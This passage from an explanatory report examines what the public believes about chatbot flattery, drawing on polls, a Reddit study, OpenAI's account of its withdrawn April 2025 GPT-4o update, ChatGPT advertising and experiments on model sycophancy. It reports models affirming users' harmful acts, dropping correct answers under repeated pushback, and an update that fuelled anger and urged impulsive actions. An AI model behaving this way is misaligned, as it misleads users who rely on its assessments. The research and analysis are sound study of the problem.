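The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. 39% said that the systems read huge amounts of text, and frequent users were more likely than non-users to know this. A third thought programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is wrong about most of the training, but companies do train chatbots partly on example answers that people have written.

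About half of respondents (51%) knew that "hallucination" means an AI making something up, while 21% thought it meant the AI creating images in its mind. The question tests vocabulary as much as understanding, since a person can know from experience that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it. Non-users scored three points higher than users, which is well within sampling error.

The analysis suggests that people who think chatbots look up exact answers in a database are likely to trust them too much. That is plausible, but these questions measured beliefs, not whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. The answer options also did not suit some respondents. A chatbot that searches the web before answering does look something up, though not an exact answer in a database. All four options described mechanisms, so a respondent who thought the chatbot was mainly trying to please users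 could not say so.

Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Even in this group, 45% described it as just a tool, "like a search engine or calculator". Another 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Among daily users, 27% called it just a tool, compared with 76% of people who used it a few times a year. The question was about people's relationship with AI, not how it works, and search engines and calculators work differently from each other, so the 45% should not be counted as evidence for the lookup theory.

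Polls about AI companies have the opposite gap. They ask what the companies want, but not how that affects an answer. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,064 American adults whether AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use for each of four purposes:

| Purpose | Yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
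| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

People could say yes to as many motives as they liked, and many attributed both selfish and benevolent ones to the companies. Since 78% said yes to power and 71% to science and medicine, at least 49% must have said yes to both. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe the companies wanted power (83% against 75%) and less likely to believe the companies wanted to make tasks easier (65% against 76%). So these opinions partly track politics, not just experience with the products.

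The poll's list had no option about keeping people chatting, selling subscriptions or showing ads, the motives most relevant to flattery. Some respondents who suspected these motives may have expressed that by agreeing that companies want power, but the poll can't show how many.

Other polls measure distrust without asking about any particular motive. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% used chatbots and 59% distrusted companies on AI. Good Morning America reports a CNN poll from the same month in which 69% trusted the companies that develop AI tools only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best. A person might distrust a company over its effect on jobs, privacy or electricity use and still believe its chatbot's advice about a rash.

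Polling about advertising comes closer to showing that people connect a motive with an answer. EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll of 1,085 adults in January 2026, in which 63% said that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less. But respondents were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical change. They might not notice the ads, or might notice them and use the results as before.

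Many people would probably endorse a motive that a pollster names but would not bring it up themselves. YouGov had an AI interview Americans about their attitudes to AI, so that respondents could raise their own topics. About a third (32%) discussed corporate responsibility, which included profit motives, transparency and the duty to explain what AI can do. When CBS News asked, far more (78%) agreed that companies want more power. The two figures don't measure the same thing, though, and talking to an AI also influences what people say.

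### Explaining flattery on Reddit

Forum users choose their own topics and words. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that is not affiliated with OpenAI. Few people use the word "sycophancy", so the researchers took related terms from 21 research papers and searched the forum for 73 of them, including "flattery", "praise" and "agreeableness". The searches covered July to December 2025 and returned 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users. They then read the material, labeled recurring ideas and grouped them into themes.

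They found three kinds of explanation for why ChatGPT flatters.

Some users called chatbots' flattery a by-product of training, which could arise without anyone at the company wanting it. They wrote that human raters give better marks to answers that affirm their views, so RLHF teaches a model to agree. Others pointed to the text the model learns from. One argued that people prefer validation to facts, and that a model that learns from people will pick up the same preference.

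Other users argued that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, as a business decision, to keep people using it, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One compared this agreeableness to the features that social networks use to keep people's attention even when this harms them. Another said that the system prompt for GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user's first message.) This is better evidence than a hunch, but it isn't an instruction to praise the user's work, and it doesn't show why the company wrote it.

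A third group blamed users. One described ChatGPT as a mirror that reflects people's feelings and views, and argued that contradictory input practically forces it to become a yes-man. Another thought that everyone shapes ChatGPT through their conversations, so one person's fondness for affirmation makes it more sycophantic for others.

The business explanation is about incentives, the mirror explanation is about how chatbots work, and the by-product explanation is about both, because it describes a training process that rewards approval. The three could all be true at once. Raters could prefer praise, a company could keep it because it is good for business, and a user could invite more of it by asking for reassurance.

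Noshin and colleagues don't establish which explanation is most popular. They estimate that 0.05% of the discussion attributed sycophancy to RLHF, which would be about 70 of the roughly 144,000 posts and comments, and they give no figure for the other two explanations. Their estimates come from counting words on lists, and they warn that the lists miss some of the ways people express themselves. The search terms also included "letter", "press", "political" and "upset", which must have brought in many posts about other things. Because the search terms came from research papers, the searches may have favored people who write like researchers.

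#### How users noticed it

The simplest sign was ChatGPT's wording. Users complained that it opened with words such as "Beautiful" or "Fantastic" and ended by offering more help, which some took as an attempt to keep them engaged. But these phrases show only that ChatGPT is being effusive, not whether its answer is correct.

Some users ran tests. One who had been relying on ChatGPT for a startup began suggesting weak business ideas, much as an experimenter might plant a wrong answer, and ChatGPT supported all of them. Others submitted their own writing, whose quality they thought they knew, or pretended to be a different person. To find out whether ChatGPT can tell good ideas from bad ones, the user would also have to submit some good ones, because a chatbot that criticizes everything would pass a test made up only of bad ideas.

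Many users compared ChatGPT with something else, such as a search engine, a book, an earlier version of ChatGPT or a rival chatbot. Some found that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. This shows that the praise wasn't inevitable, though the criticism may have been wrong. Users also noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself, for instance when they reworded a question. One concluded that it seemed "optimized to agree with the user". Some reversals may have been due more to chance than to a tendency to please users.

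#### What they did about it

The researchers estimated that about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Users told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, gave it a more critical persona, or asked what they were overlooking. One user reported that starting an instruction with "Be" worked better than "You are". Another compared ChatGPT to a toddler, saying it responded better to being told what to do than what not to do. These are individual impressions, and the posts don't show whether the answers became more accurate or only less friendly.

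Another common suggestion was to ask neutral questions. One user gave the example of someone who feels unwell after eating a banana. If they mention this and ask whether bananas are an allergen, the user wrote, ChatGPT will scare them into never eating bananas again, but if they ask for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, it will give a balanced reply. The second question doesn't hint at the answer the person expects, but it also leaves out the symptom, which is what a doctor would most want to know.

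Other people skipped over the compliments, switched to a different chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The user who had tested ChatGPT with weak business ideas wrote custom instructions and also moved to Grok, a rival chatbot, because it called an offensive joke rude. Grok's bluntness about a joke doesn't show that it can judge a business plan.

One user's story shows how a theory about a chatbot's incentives can leave someone worse informed. ChatGPT's praise had convinced this user that a project would succeed. When people began to say that ChatGPT was intentionally designed to flatter, the user lost all confidence, abandoned the project and wrote that they could no longer tell what was real. Learning about the motive gave them a good reason to disregard the praise, which left them with no assessment of the project, but they acted as though they had received a negative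 one.

People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often valued ChatGPT's affirmation, and a self-described mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. For someone who wants comfort, knowing that a chatbot tends to affirm people isn't necessarily a reason to stop using it. The risk is that the chatbot keeps affirming them when the conversation turns to a decision, such as whether to cut off a friend. Some users reported worrying about this.

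The researchers estimate that 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive emotion toward sycophancy or related behavior and 9.46% expressed serious concern. These figures don't show that opinion was evenly divided, because the researchers assessed sentiment with a dictionary that links words to emotions. A user who quoted ChatGPT's "Fantastic" to complain about it could add to the positive count.

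People who find ChatGPT's tone unremarkable have little reason to post about it on forums, and Noshin and colleagues note that Reddit's users tend to be young, Western and comfortable with technology. The researchers also reworded the quotations in the paper to protect users' privacy, so the exact phrasing of a theory isn't reliable evidence. For comparison, 28% of the emotional and social users in Rainie and Husser's survey had given a chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them, though some may have asked it to be kinder.

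The posts also don't show that a belief about sycophancy caused anyone to act differently. Noshin and colleagues don't report which explanations went with which responses. Someone might write custom instructions because they blame RLHF, or they might find the praise annoying, look for a fix, and read about RLHF along the way. The interviews and polls have the same limitation, since none of them changed people's beliefs and then observed their behavior.

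### Noticing manipulation and assigning blame

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants examples of "dark patterns" in chatbots. Some participants did not notice the flattery, though on Reddit it can seem impossible to miss. In web design, where the term comes from, dark patterns are interfaces that mislead or pressure people into things they would not otherwise do, such as keeping a subscription because the cancel button is hidden. Shi and colleagues define a chatbot's dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive ways of interacting that steer users toward beliefs, decisions or behavior they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not anyone intended this.

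Each participant went through 11 scenarios. In each one they compared two chatbot replies, one with a dark pattern and one without. They then said which they preferred, whether they saw anything manipulative, how they would respond and who was responsible. The patterns included biased framing, trying to get personal information and prolonging the conversation.

Participants readily noticed replies that broke strong social norms, such as a chatbot claiming an authority it didn't have or starting sexual role-play. They also noticed apparent commercial agendas, intrusive questions, overconfidence and unfounded agreement. They more often overlooked politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or accepted them as how chatbots normally talk. This happened especially when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgment, like the café owner who asked about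 her plan because she wasn't sure of it.

Unlike her, the participants saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one and had been asked to look for a problem. People would probably notice less in ordinary use. In a survey of 500 American users of language models, 21% said they had felt manipulated by the model (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025). That figure can't include anyone who was manipulated without noticing, and it may include people who mistook honest disagreement for manipulation.

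Most of Shi and colleagues' participants resisted a pattern when they considered it deceptive or at odds with what they wanted. A smaller group accepted such replies or even preferred them, because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. So people who recognized a manipulative reply didn't always reject it. Similarly, some Reddit users knew that ChatGPT was flattering them and were glad of it.

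Participants disagreed about whether to blame the companies and developers, the model itself or the users, and they often described responsibility as shared or unclear. The Reddit explanations divide similarly, with the company responsible in the business theory and the user responsible in the mirror theory. Explanations based on training by-products are harder to classify, because a company can be responsible for a result it did not intend.

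What people blame could affect what they try next. They might switch to another company's chatbot if they blame the company, rewrite their prompts if they blame those, or wait for the next version if they blame the model. They could do any of these without checking the answer they already have.

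## How well these theories match the record of how chatbots are trained

The Reddit users who blamed OpenAI, the training process or one another for ChatGPT's flattery were mostly guessing, but some evidence is public. OpenAI has explained how one update went wrong, researchers have measured how readily many models side with their users, and ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. This is enough to roughly check three common beliefs: that the chatbot was trained to please its users, that the company wants them hooked, and that the chatbot says what advertisers pay for.

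### "It was trained to please me"

Because RLHF trains on raters' choices, a mild taste for agreement among them can turn into a strong habit in the chatbot.

Suppose raters compare a flattering assessment of the café plan with a frank one, and 60% of them pick the flattering one. To fit those choices, the reward model has to score the flattering answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41 points. Training then maximizes the average score minus the charge for drifting away from the earlier model. That problem has an exact solution:

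$$\frac{\pi(\text{flattering})}{\pi(\text{frank})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{flattering})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{frank})} \times e^{(r_{\text{flattering}} - r_{\text{frank}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the earlier model wrote each kind of answer half the time. If $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for departing from the earlier model, is 1, the new model flatters 60% of the time, which matches how often raters preferred the flattering answer. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponential comes to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the new model flatters 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this solution and mixes several scores, so these numbers only illustrate how a chatbot can end up far more one-sided than the people who rated it.

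Raters do seem to have some preference for answers that agree with the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters sometimes preferred such answers even when they were no more truthful.

#### The update OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, which OpenAI released and withdrew within days in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates using reinforcement learning with scores from several sources. In choosing the scores, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), and liked by users. Pleasing users was therefore one of several parts of the training objective.

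The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

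An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank assessment of the café plan gets a main score 1 point higher than a flattering one, but a thumbs score 2 points lower. If the main score counts for 80% of the total and the thumbs score for the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. If the main score counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off. But the results of its standard behavior tests looked good, though none of the tests tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and began the release on Thursday, April 24. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring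 the previous model.

This record fits the Reddit explanation that flattery is a by-product of training, since the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. It doesn't fit the version of that explanation in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026), which attributes the episode to human raters who rewarded cheerful answers. The new signal OpenAI described came from ordinary users' clicks. That lends some support to the Reddit user who thought one person's fondness for affirmation makes ChatGPT more sycophantic for others. People's clicks can shape the next version of the model, although a conversation doesn't change the model while it is going on.

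People at OpenAI also decided to go ahead with the release knowing that testers had doubts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, OpenAI concedes that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both accounts come from the company at fault, and neither gives the weights of the scores or compares training with and without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from that signal.

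#### Other models

Flattery extended beyond one bad update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers gave the models requests for advice, Reddit posts where other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then judged whether each reply affirmed what the person had done or planned to do.

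The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean a difference of 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the advice requests, people affirmed 39% of actions and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed 51%, and the human figure was zero because the researchers had picked posts that voters condemned. On the harmful acts, the models affirmed 47%. Those three results average about 49, and a relative increase can't be calculated from a human figure of zero.

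The people in this comparison were tougher than many advisers would be. For the preprint under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took their human answers from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who have no personal relationship with the writer to protect. A friend might well affirm more. The result shows that the models were softer than these public advisers and approved of some things that almost nobody should.

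Newer models show the same tendency. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

Naveed and Fain tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. In one test, it read the same conflict described from opposite sides, and in 25% of 1,591 pairs it told both parties that they weren't at fault. In another, they compared its feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user. Setting ties aside, the feedback was more positive in 79.5% of comparisons after the user said "I wrote" the work, and in 45.6% after "I did not write" it. This supports the café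 owner's idea of presenting her plan as a competitor's. But she shouldn't say she dislikes it, because when users said they disliked the work, the feedback became more positive in only 2.2% of comparisons.

### "The company wants me hooked"

OpenAI denies this, or something close to it, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The company wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promised to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

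The denial, read literally, covers only one measure. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it compares when it tests a new version on a small share of users. It didn't say which patterns or how much they counted, and its practice may have changed since. Watching usage has a legitimate purpose, because a sudden drop can reveal that a model is broken. But it also lets engagement shape a chatbot without appearing in any training formula. If a company trains five versions and releases the one that people return to most, the café owner gets much the same chatbot as if the company had trained it for return visits.

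After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a better target than a click made seconds after a flattering reply. But satisfied users and hooked users both come back, so to tell them apart, a company would have to ask users how they feel about their chatbot use or check how their decisions turned out.

The business motive is easier to document. OpenAI charges $8 a month in the United States for Go, its cheapest subscription, and more for other plans. It also sells ads. When the ads began, advertisers paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. More conversations therefore gave OpenAI more ad space to sell, as with a social media feed. Subscriptions complicate the comparison, because a customer who opens a café because of a chatbot's empty praise and goes broke is likely to cancel.

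#### Whether flattery keeps people coming back

The theory that companies flatter people to hook them depends on flattery working. In the one experiment by Cheng and colleagues that used live conversations, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One affirmed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other was built not to. People who got the affirming chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than people who got the other one. Yet they trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint, they also rated its quality 9% higher. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies therefore have little reason to reduce sycophancy.

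Naveed and Fain found a similar preference. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be "objective", softly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth version unchanged. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. However, they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

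Conlon and Schwardmann also compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though that difference could be due to chance.

| Study | A less agreeable chatbot, compared with an ordinary one | A more agreeable chatbot, compared with an ordinary one |
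|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Trusted less, and people were less inclined to return | Not tested |
| Naveed and Fain | Rated lower for respect, satisfaction and trust | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | Slightly less useful and enjoyable |

The three studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. People seem to dislike a chatbot that is clearly less agreeable than the ones they know, but they don't ask for more agreement than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no increase in sycophancy among models released since 2024, which is evidence against the idea that competition keeps pushing chatbots toward more flattery. Companies may still be pleasing people for profit, though, because they may have stopped at the level of sycophancy that customers like best.

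All three studies measured reactions within minutes or, at most, about an hour. The GPT-4o episode is a reason not to rely too heavily on such early reactions, since users in OpenAI's small test liked a version that the company withdrew days after releasing it to everyone.

#### Approval and accuracy

Naveed and Fain call their main finding an accuracy-approval gap. They had each version answer factual questions and then challenged it repeatedly, as a user who believed a wrong answer might. The objective version finished with 81.9% correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. On ordinary test questions, with no user pushing back, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%. So the instructions changed how well the model kept to correct answers when challenged, but barely changed what it knew. A company that trained on satisfaction ratings like these would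 move its model away from the version that best kept to correct answers.

That inference needs care, because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. The people who marked down the objective version were discussing matters of opinion and never saw it defend a correct fact. They may also have disliked its tone rather than being contradicted. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one of their experiments, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral. This made no detectable difference to how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Making a chatbot sound colder would therefore not necessarily protect people's judgment.

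In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. Another model graded the final emails about equally good whichever version people had used. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the softly sycophantic one. The objective version had been more accurate in the other tests, but that brought no visible benefit here, although writing an email to complain about noisy neighbors may be too easy a task to show one.

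Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence that a sycophantic chatbot can still help. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings or sharing money with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they either decided at once or first talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the person's leaning.

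After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If they had simply followed that slant, their choices should have moved further apart. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot did not clearly widen or narrow the gap.

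The most likely reason is that a slanted adviser still gives information. For example, a chatbot that gives three reasons to open the café may also give one reason to wait. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. They also converged more among frequent AI users than infrequent ones, perhaps because frequent users had learned to discount the chatbot's slant. These are correlations, and other differences between the conversations or the people could explain them.

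The gain in accuracy is small. The experiment measured people's final errors, not how often they accepted right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether they got better at telling the two apart. Participants also didn't discuss anything like a quarrel with a spouse, and Conlon and Schwardmann say sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake. They also point out that Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other, but not with having no chatbot. For the café owner, the finding is a reason not to infer "its advice is worthless" from "it wants to keep me".

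### "It says what advertisers pay for"

This belief has become more plausible in the past year because advertisers now pay OpenAI. The company announced in January 2026 that it would show ads in ChatGPT, and launched them on February 9 for logged-in American adults on its free and Go plans. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI counted 89 countries with ads, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83.

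The revenue has grown quickly too. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the company's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping spike, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Even the higher figure is about $2.50 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 for a year of Go at the American price. The average includes people who never see an ad, but it suggests that OpenAI still gains much more when a free user starts paying than when the same user sees a few more ads.

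OpenAI's stated rule is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company labels ads and puts them below the answer. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, OpenAI (2026) repeated that only people on the free and Go plans would see ads. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

In ChatGPT's published design, the conversation is used to choose the ads. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model then reads the chat and selects candidate ads. An auction follows, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). If the ad system fails, ChatGPT still replies. The ads are based on the topic of the current conversation, not past chats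 or stored memories, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The design OpenAI describes is supposed to prevent advertisers from buying answers, but it can still look to users as if they do. Someone who asks about espresso machines, gets an answer that names a brand, and sees an ad for a machine underneath might naturally guess that the advertiser paid for the answer. In OpenAI's design, the ad was chosen to match the question, and the chatbot may have named the brand simply because people write about it a lot.

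That is still a company describing its own product. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that labeling the ads isn't enough, because users can't see the training data or the fine-tuning and so can't check whether OpenAI has biased answers toward a product. Outsiders could partly test for this without that access by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, or before and after a brand starts a campaign, and counting how often the answers recommend the brand. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees the ads, rather than whether the answers favor advertised products.

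The rules may also change. For its first test, OpenAI said ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. By August it was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had revised its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). A user who checked the rules in spring could easily have been wrong about them by autumn. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers is separate from its policy on who may advertise, and the company was still repeating that promise at the end of August.

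### Does "sycophantic" imply a motive?

"Trained to please" attributes the wish to please to the company or its training process, while "sycophantic" seems to attribute it to the model. Germani and Spitale object to "sycophantic" for that reason, arguing that a sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage and a language model has no interests to advance. The term has always described a person with a purpose, even in ancient Greece, where it meant an informer. They propose "complacent" for a model that tends to go along with what the user says without questioning it.

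Germani and Spitale separate the developers from the model because, if researchers keep calling models sycophantic, people may blame a machine's character and overlook the scores that produced the behavior. Well-meaning developers may build a complacent model by accident, because agreement earns good ratings. Some developers may exploit the same tendency on purpose to keep users comfortable. Others may train against it by rewarding correction. In all three cases, only people could be sycophants. This distinction is close to the one between a company's business goal and a model's learned behavior. It helps explain the GPT-4o case, where the flattery was apparently unplanned but the decision to release the model was deliberate.

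The new word has problems too, starting with the fact that complacency, like sycophancy, is a human failing. Automation researchers already use "complacency" for people who don't watch a machine closely enough, so in a study of chatbots it could mean either the model's agreement or the user's failure to check it. The word also sounds passive, which suits a chatbot that lets a false claim stand but not one that fuels anger or calls a weak business plan brilliant. And researchers can define sycophancy by a model's behavior without attributing motives to it, as Cheng and colleagues do when they count affirming replies.

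It is unclear whether the label affects how people use chatbots. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a flatterer might try to catch it lying, while someone who thinks it goes along with its prompt might reword the question. Rewording the question better fits how these systems work.

#### Misconceptions about the machinery

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) sorts mistaken folk theories by the true idea each one starts from. Lin uses "folk" to describe how a theory explains things, not to imply that the people who hold it lack expertise, and finds such theories among researchers and in publishers' policies as well as among the public.

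| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Training starts with predicting the next token | Later training and tools change what the system can do |
| It is the average of the internet | The model learns patterns from a huge body of text | Bland answers often come from a company's settings, not from the mathematics |
| It just memorizes its training data | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most answers recombine patterns from many sources |
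| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model stays fixed during use, but the product may store chats | What matters is where the company keeps information and when it reuses it |
| RLHF is a removable filter on a neutral core | Companies do also add separate filters | RLHF changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Skill at a task doesn't prove there is a mind, and the lack of one doesn't rule out skill |

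None of the six is an incentive theory. Of the six, the one about memorized data is closest to the popular belief that chatbots look up exact answers.

Lin argues that a chatbot has no neutral core, because even in the first stage of training the model picks up the habits and omissions of its training text. The misconception about RLHF matters most for people who think that a chatbot was trained to please, since they may think the right instruction would reveal a frank adviser underneath the polite one. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids some political topics. Part of the censorship is in filters around the official app, and part is in the model itself. Other groups have reduced the censorship in the model, but only by retraining or editing it.

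Instructions can still change a chatbot's behavior a lot. On one set of questions, Naveed and Fain's ordinary version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time and their objective version 54.8%, where 50% would be neutral. But the objective version still validated users in half of its replies about social situations. Similarly, OpenAI removed much of the harm from GPT-4o by changing its system prompt, but replaced the model anyway.

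### Which beliefs hold up

The belief "it was trained to please me" is mostly right. Approval was one of the scores used in training in at least one well-documented case, and every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user. But "me" is less accurate, because the ratings came from other people. A user who prefers blunt criticism gets a chatbot shaped by the tastes of people who don't.

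The belief that "the company wants me hooked" is partly right. OpenAI earns more when people keep using ChatGPT and has looked at usage when testing new versions. No one has proven that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to increase the time people spend using it, and the company denies doing so. The stronger belief that competition makes chatbots ever more flattering doesn't fit the measurements since 2024.

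According to ChatGPT's published design, the belief that "it says what advertisers pay for" is wrong about its answers, though it is true of the labeled box below them. Outsiders have checked this belief less than the other two, and a change in company policy could make it true more quickly than either of them.

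## Formal models of what a user should infer from an incentive

A person can be right about a chatbot's incentives and still draw the wrong conclusion from its answers. To work out the right conclusion, it helps to start with a hypothetical user who knows that the chatbot flatters and exactly how often, which is more than any real user knows.

### Discounting praise and heeding criticism

Suppose the café owner thinks her plan is as likely to be sound as unsound. She could ask an even-handed adviser, who approves 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, or a flattering one, who approves 95% of sound plans and 70% of unsound ones. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. For approval, it gives

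$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{approval} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})}.$$

At even odds the prior probabilities cancel. Approval from the even-handed adviser raises her confidence to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or 82%. Approval from the flatterer raises it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or 58%. The same calculation with the rejection rates gives the last row of the table.

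| Her confidence that the plan is sound | Even-handed adviser | Flattering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 50% | 50% |
| After approval | 82% | 58% |
| After disapproval | 11% | 14% |

Flattery makes approval nearly uninformative but hardly changes how informative disapproval is. Out of 100 sound plans and 100 unsound ones, the flatterer approves 165, of which 70 are unsound, and rejects 35, of which 30 are unsound. The owner should therefore give its praise little weight but still heed its criticism. If she ignored everything it said, she would still think a rejected plan had a 50% chance of being sound, when the chance is only 14%.

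Whether the flattering chatbot is worth asking depends on what the user would do without its advice. If she needs to be 70% sure before she risks her savings, its approval can't make her sure enough, so she wouldn't risk them whatever it said. It is more useful to a user who is 50% sure and already intends to go ahead, because its criticism could stop her.

Criticism from a flatterer isn't always informative. If it approved 95% of sound plans and 95% of unsound ones, its rejections would be unrelated to a plan's quality, and the user should ignore them as well as its approvals. Telling a chatbot to be harsh can reverse the usual advice to discount praise and trust criticism. An adviser that approves 60% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones raises her confidence to 86% when it approves and lowers it only to 31% when it doesn't. She should therefore give its praise more weight than the even-handed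 adviser's, and its criticism less.

### A slant that users can subtract

When a flatterer gives yes-or-no verdicts, some information is lost for good, because the same "yes" covers many sound and unsound plans. A number can survive flattery better. In a model in their appendix, Conlon and Schwardmann suppose that an AI forms an honest but imperfect estimate $s$ and reports

$$m = s + \beta d,$$

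where $d$ is +1 or −1 depending on which way the user leans, and $\beta$ is the strength of the slant. A rational user subtracts the slant she expects. She then averages the result with her own view, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

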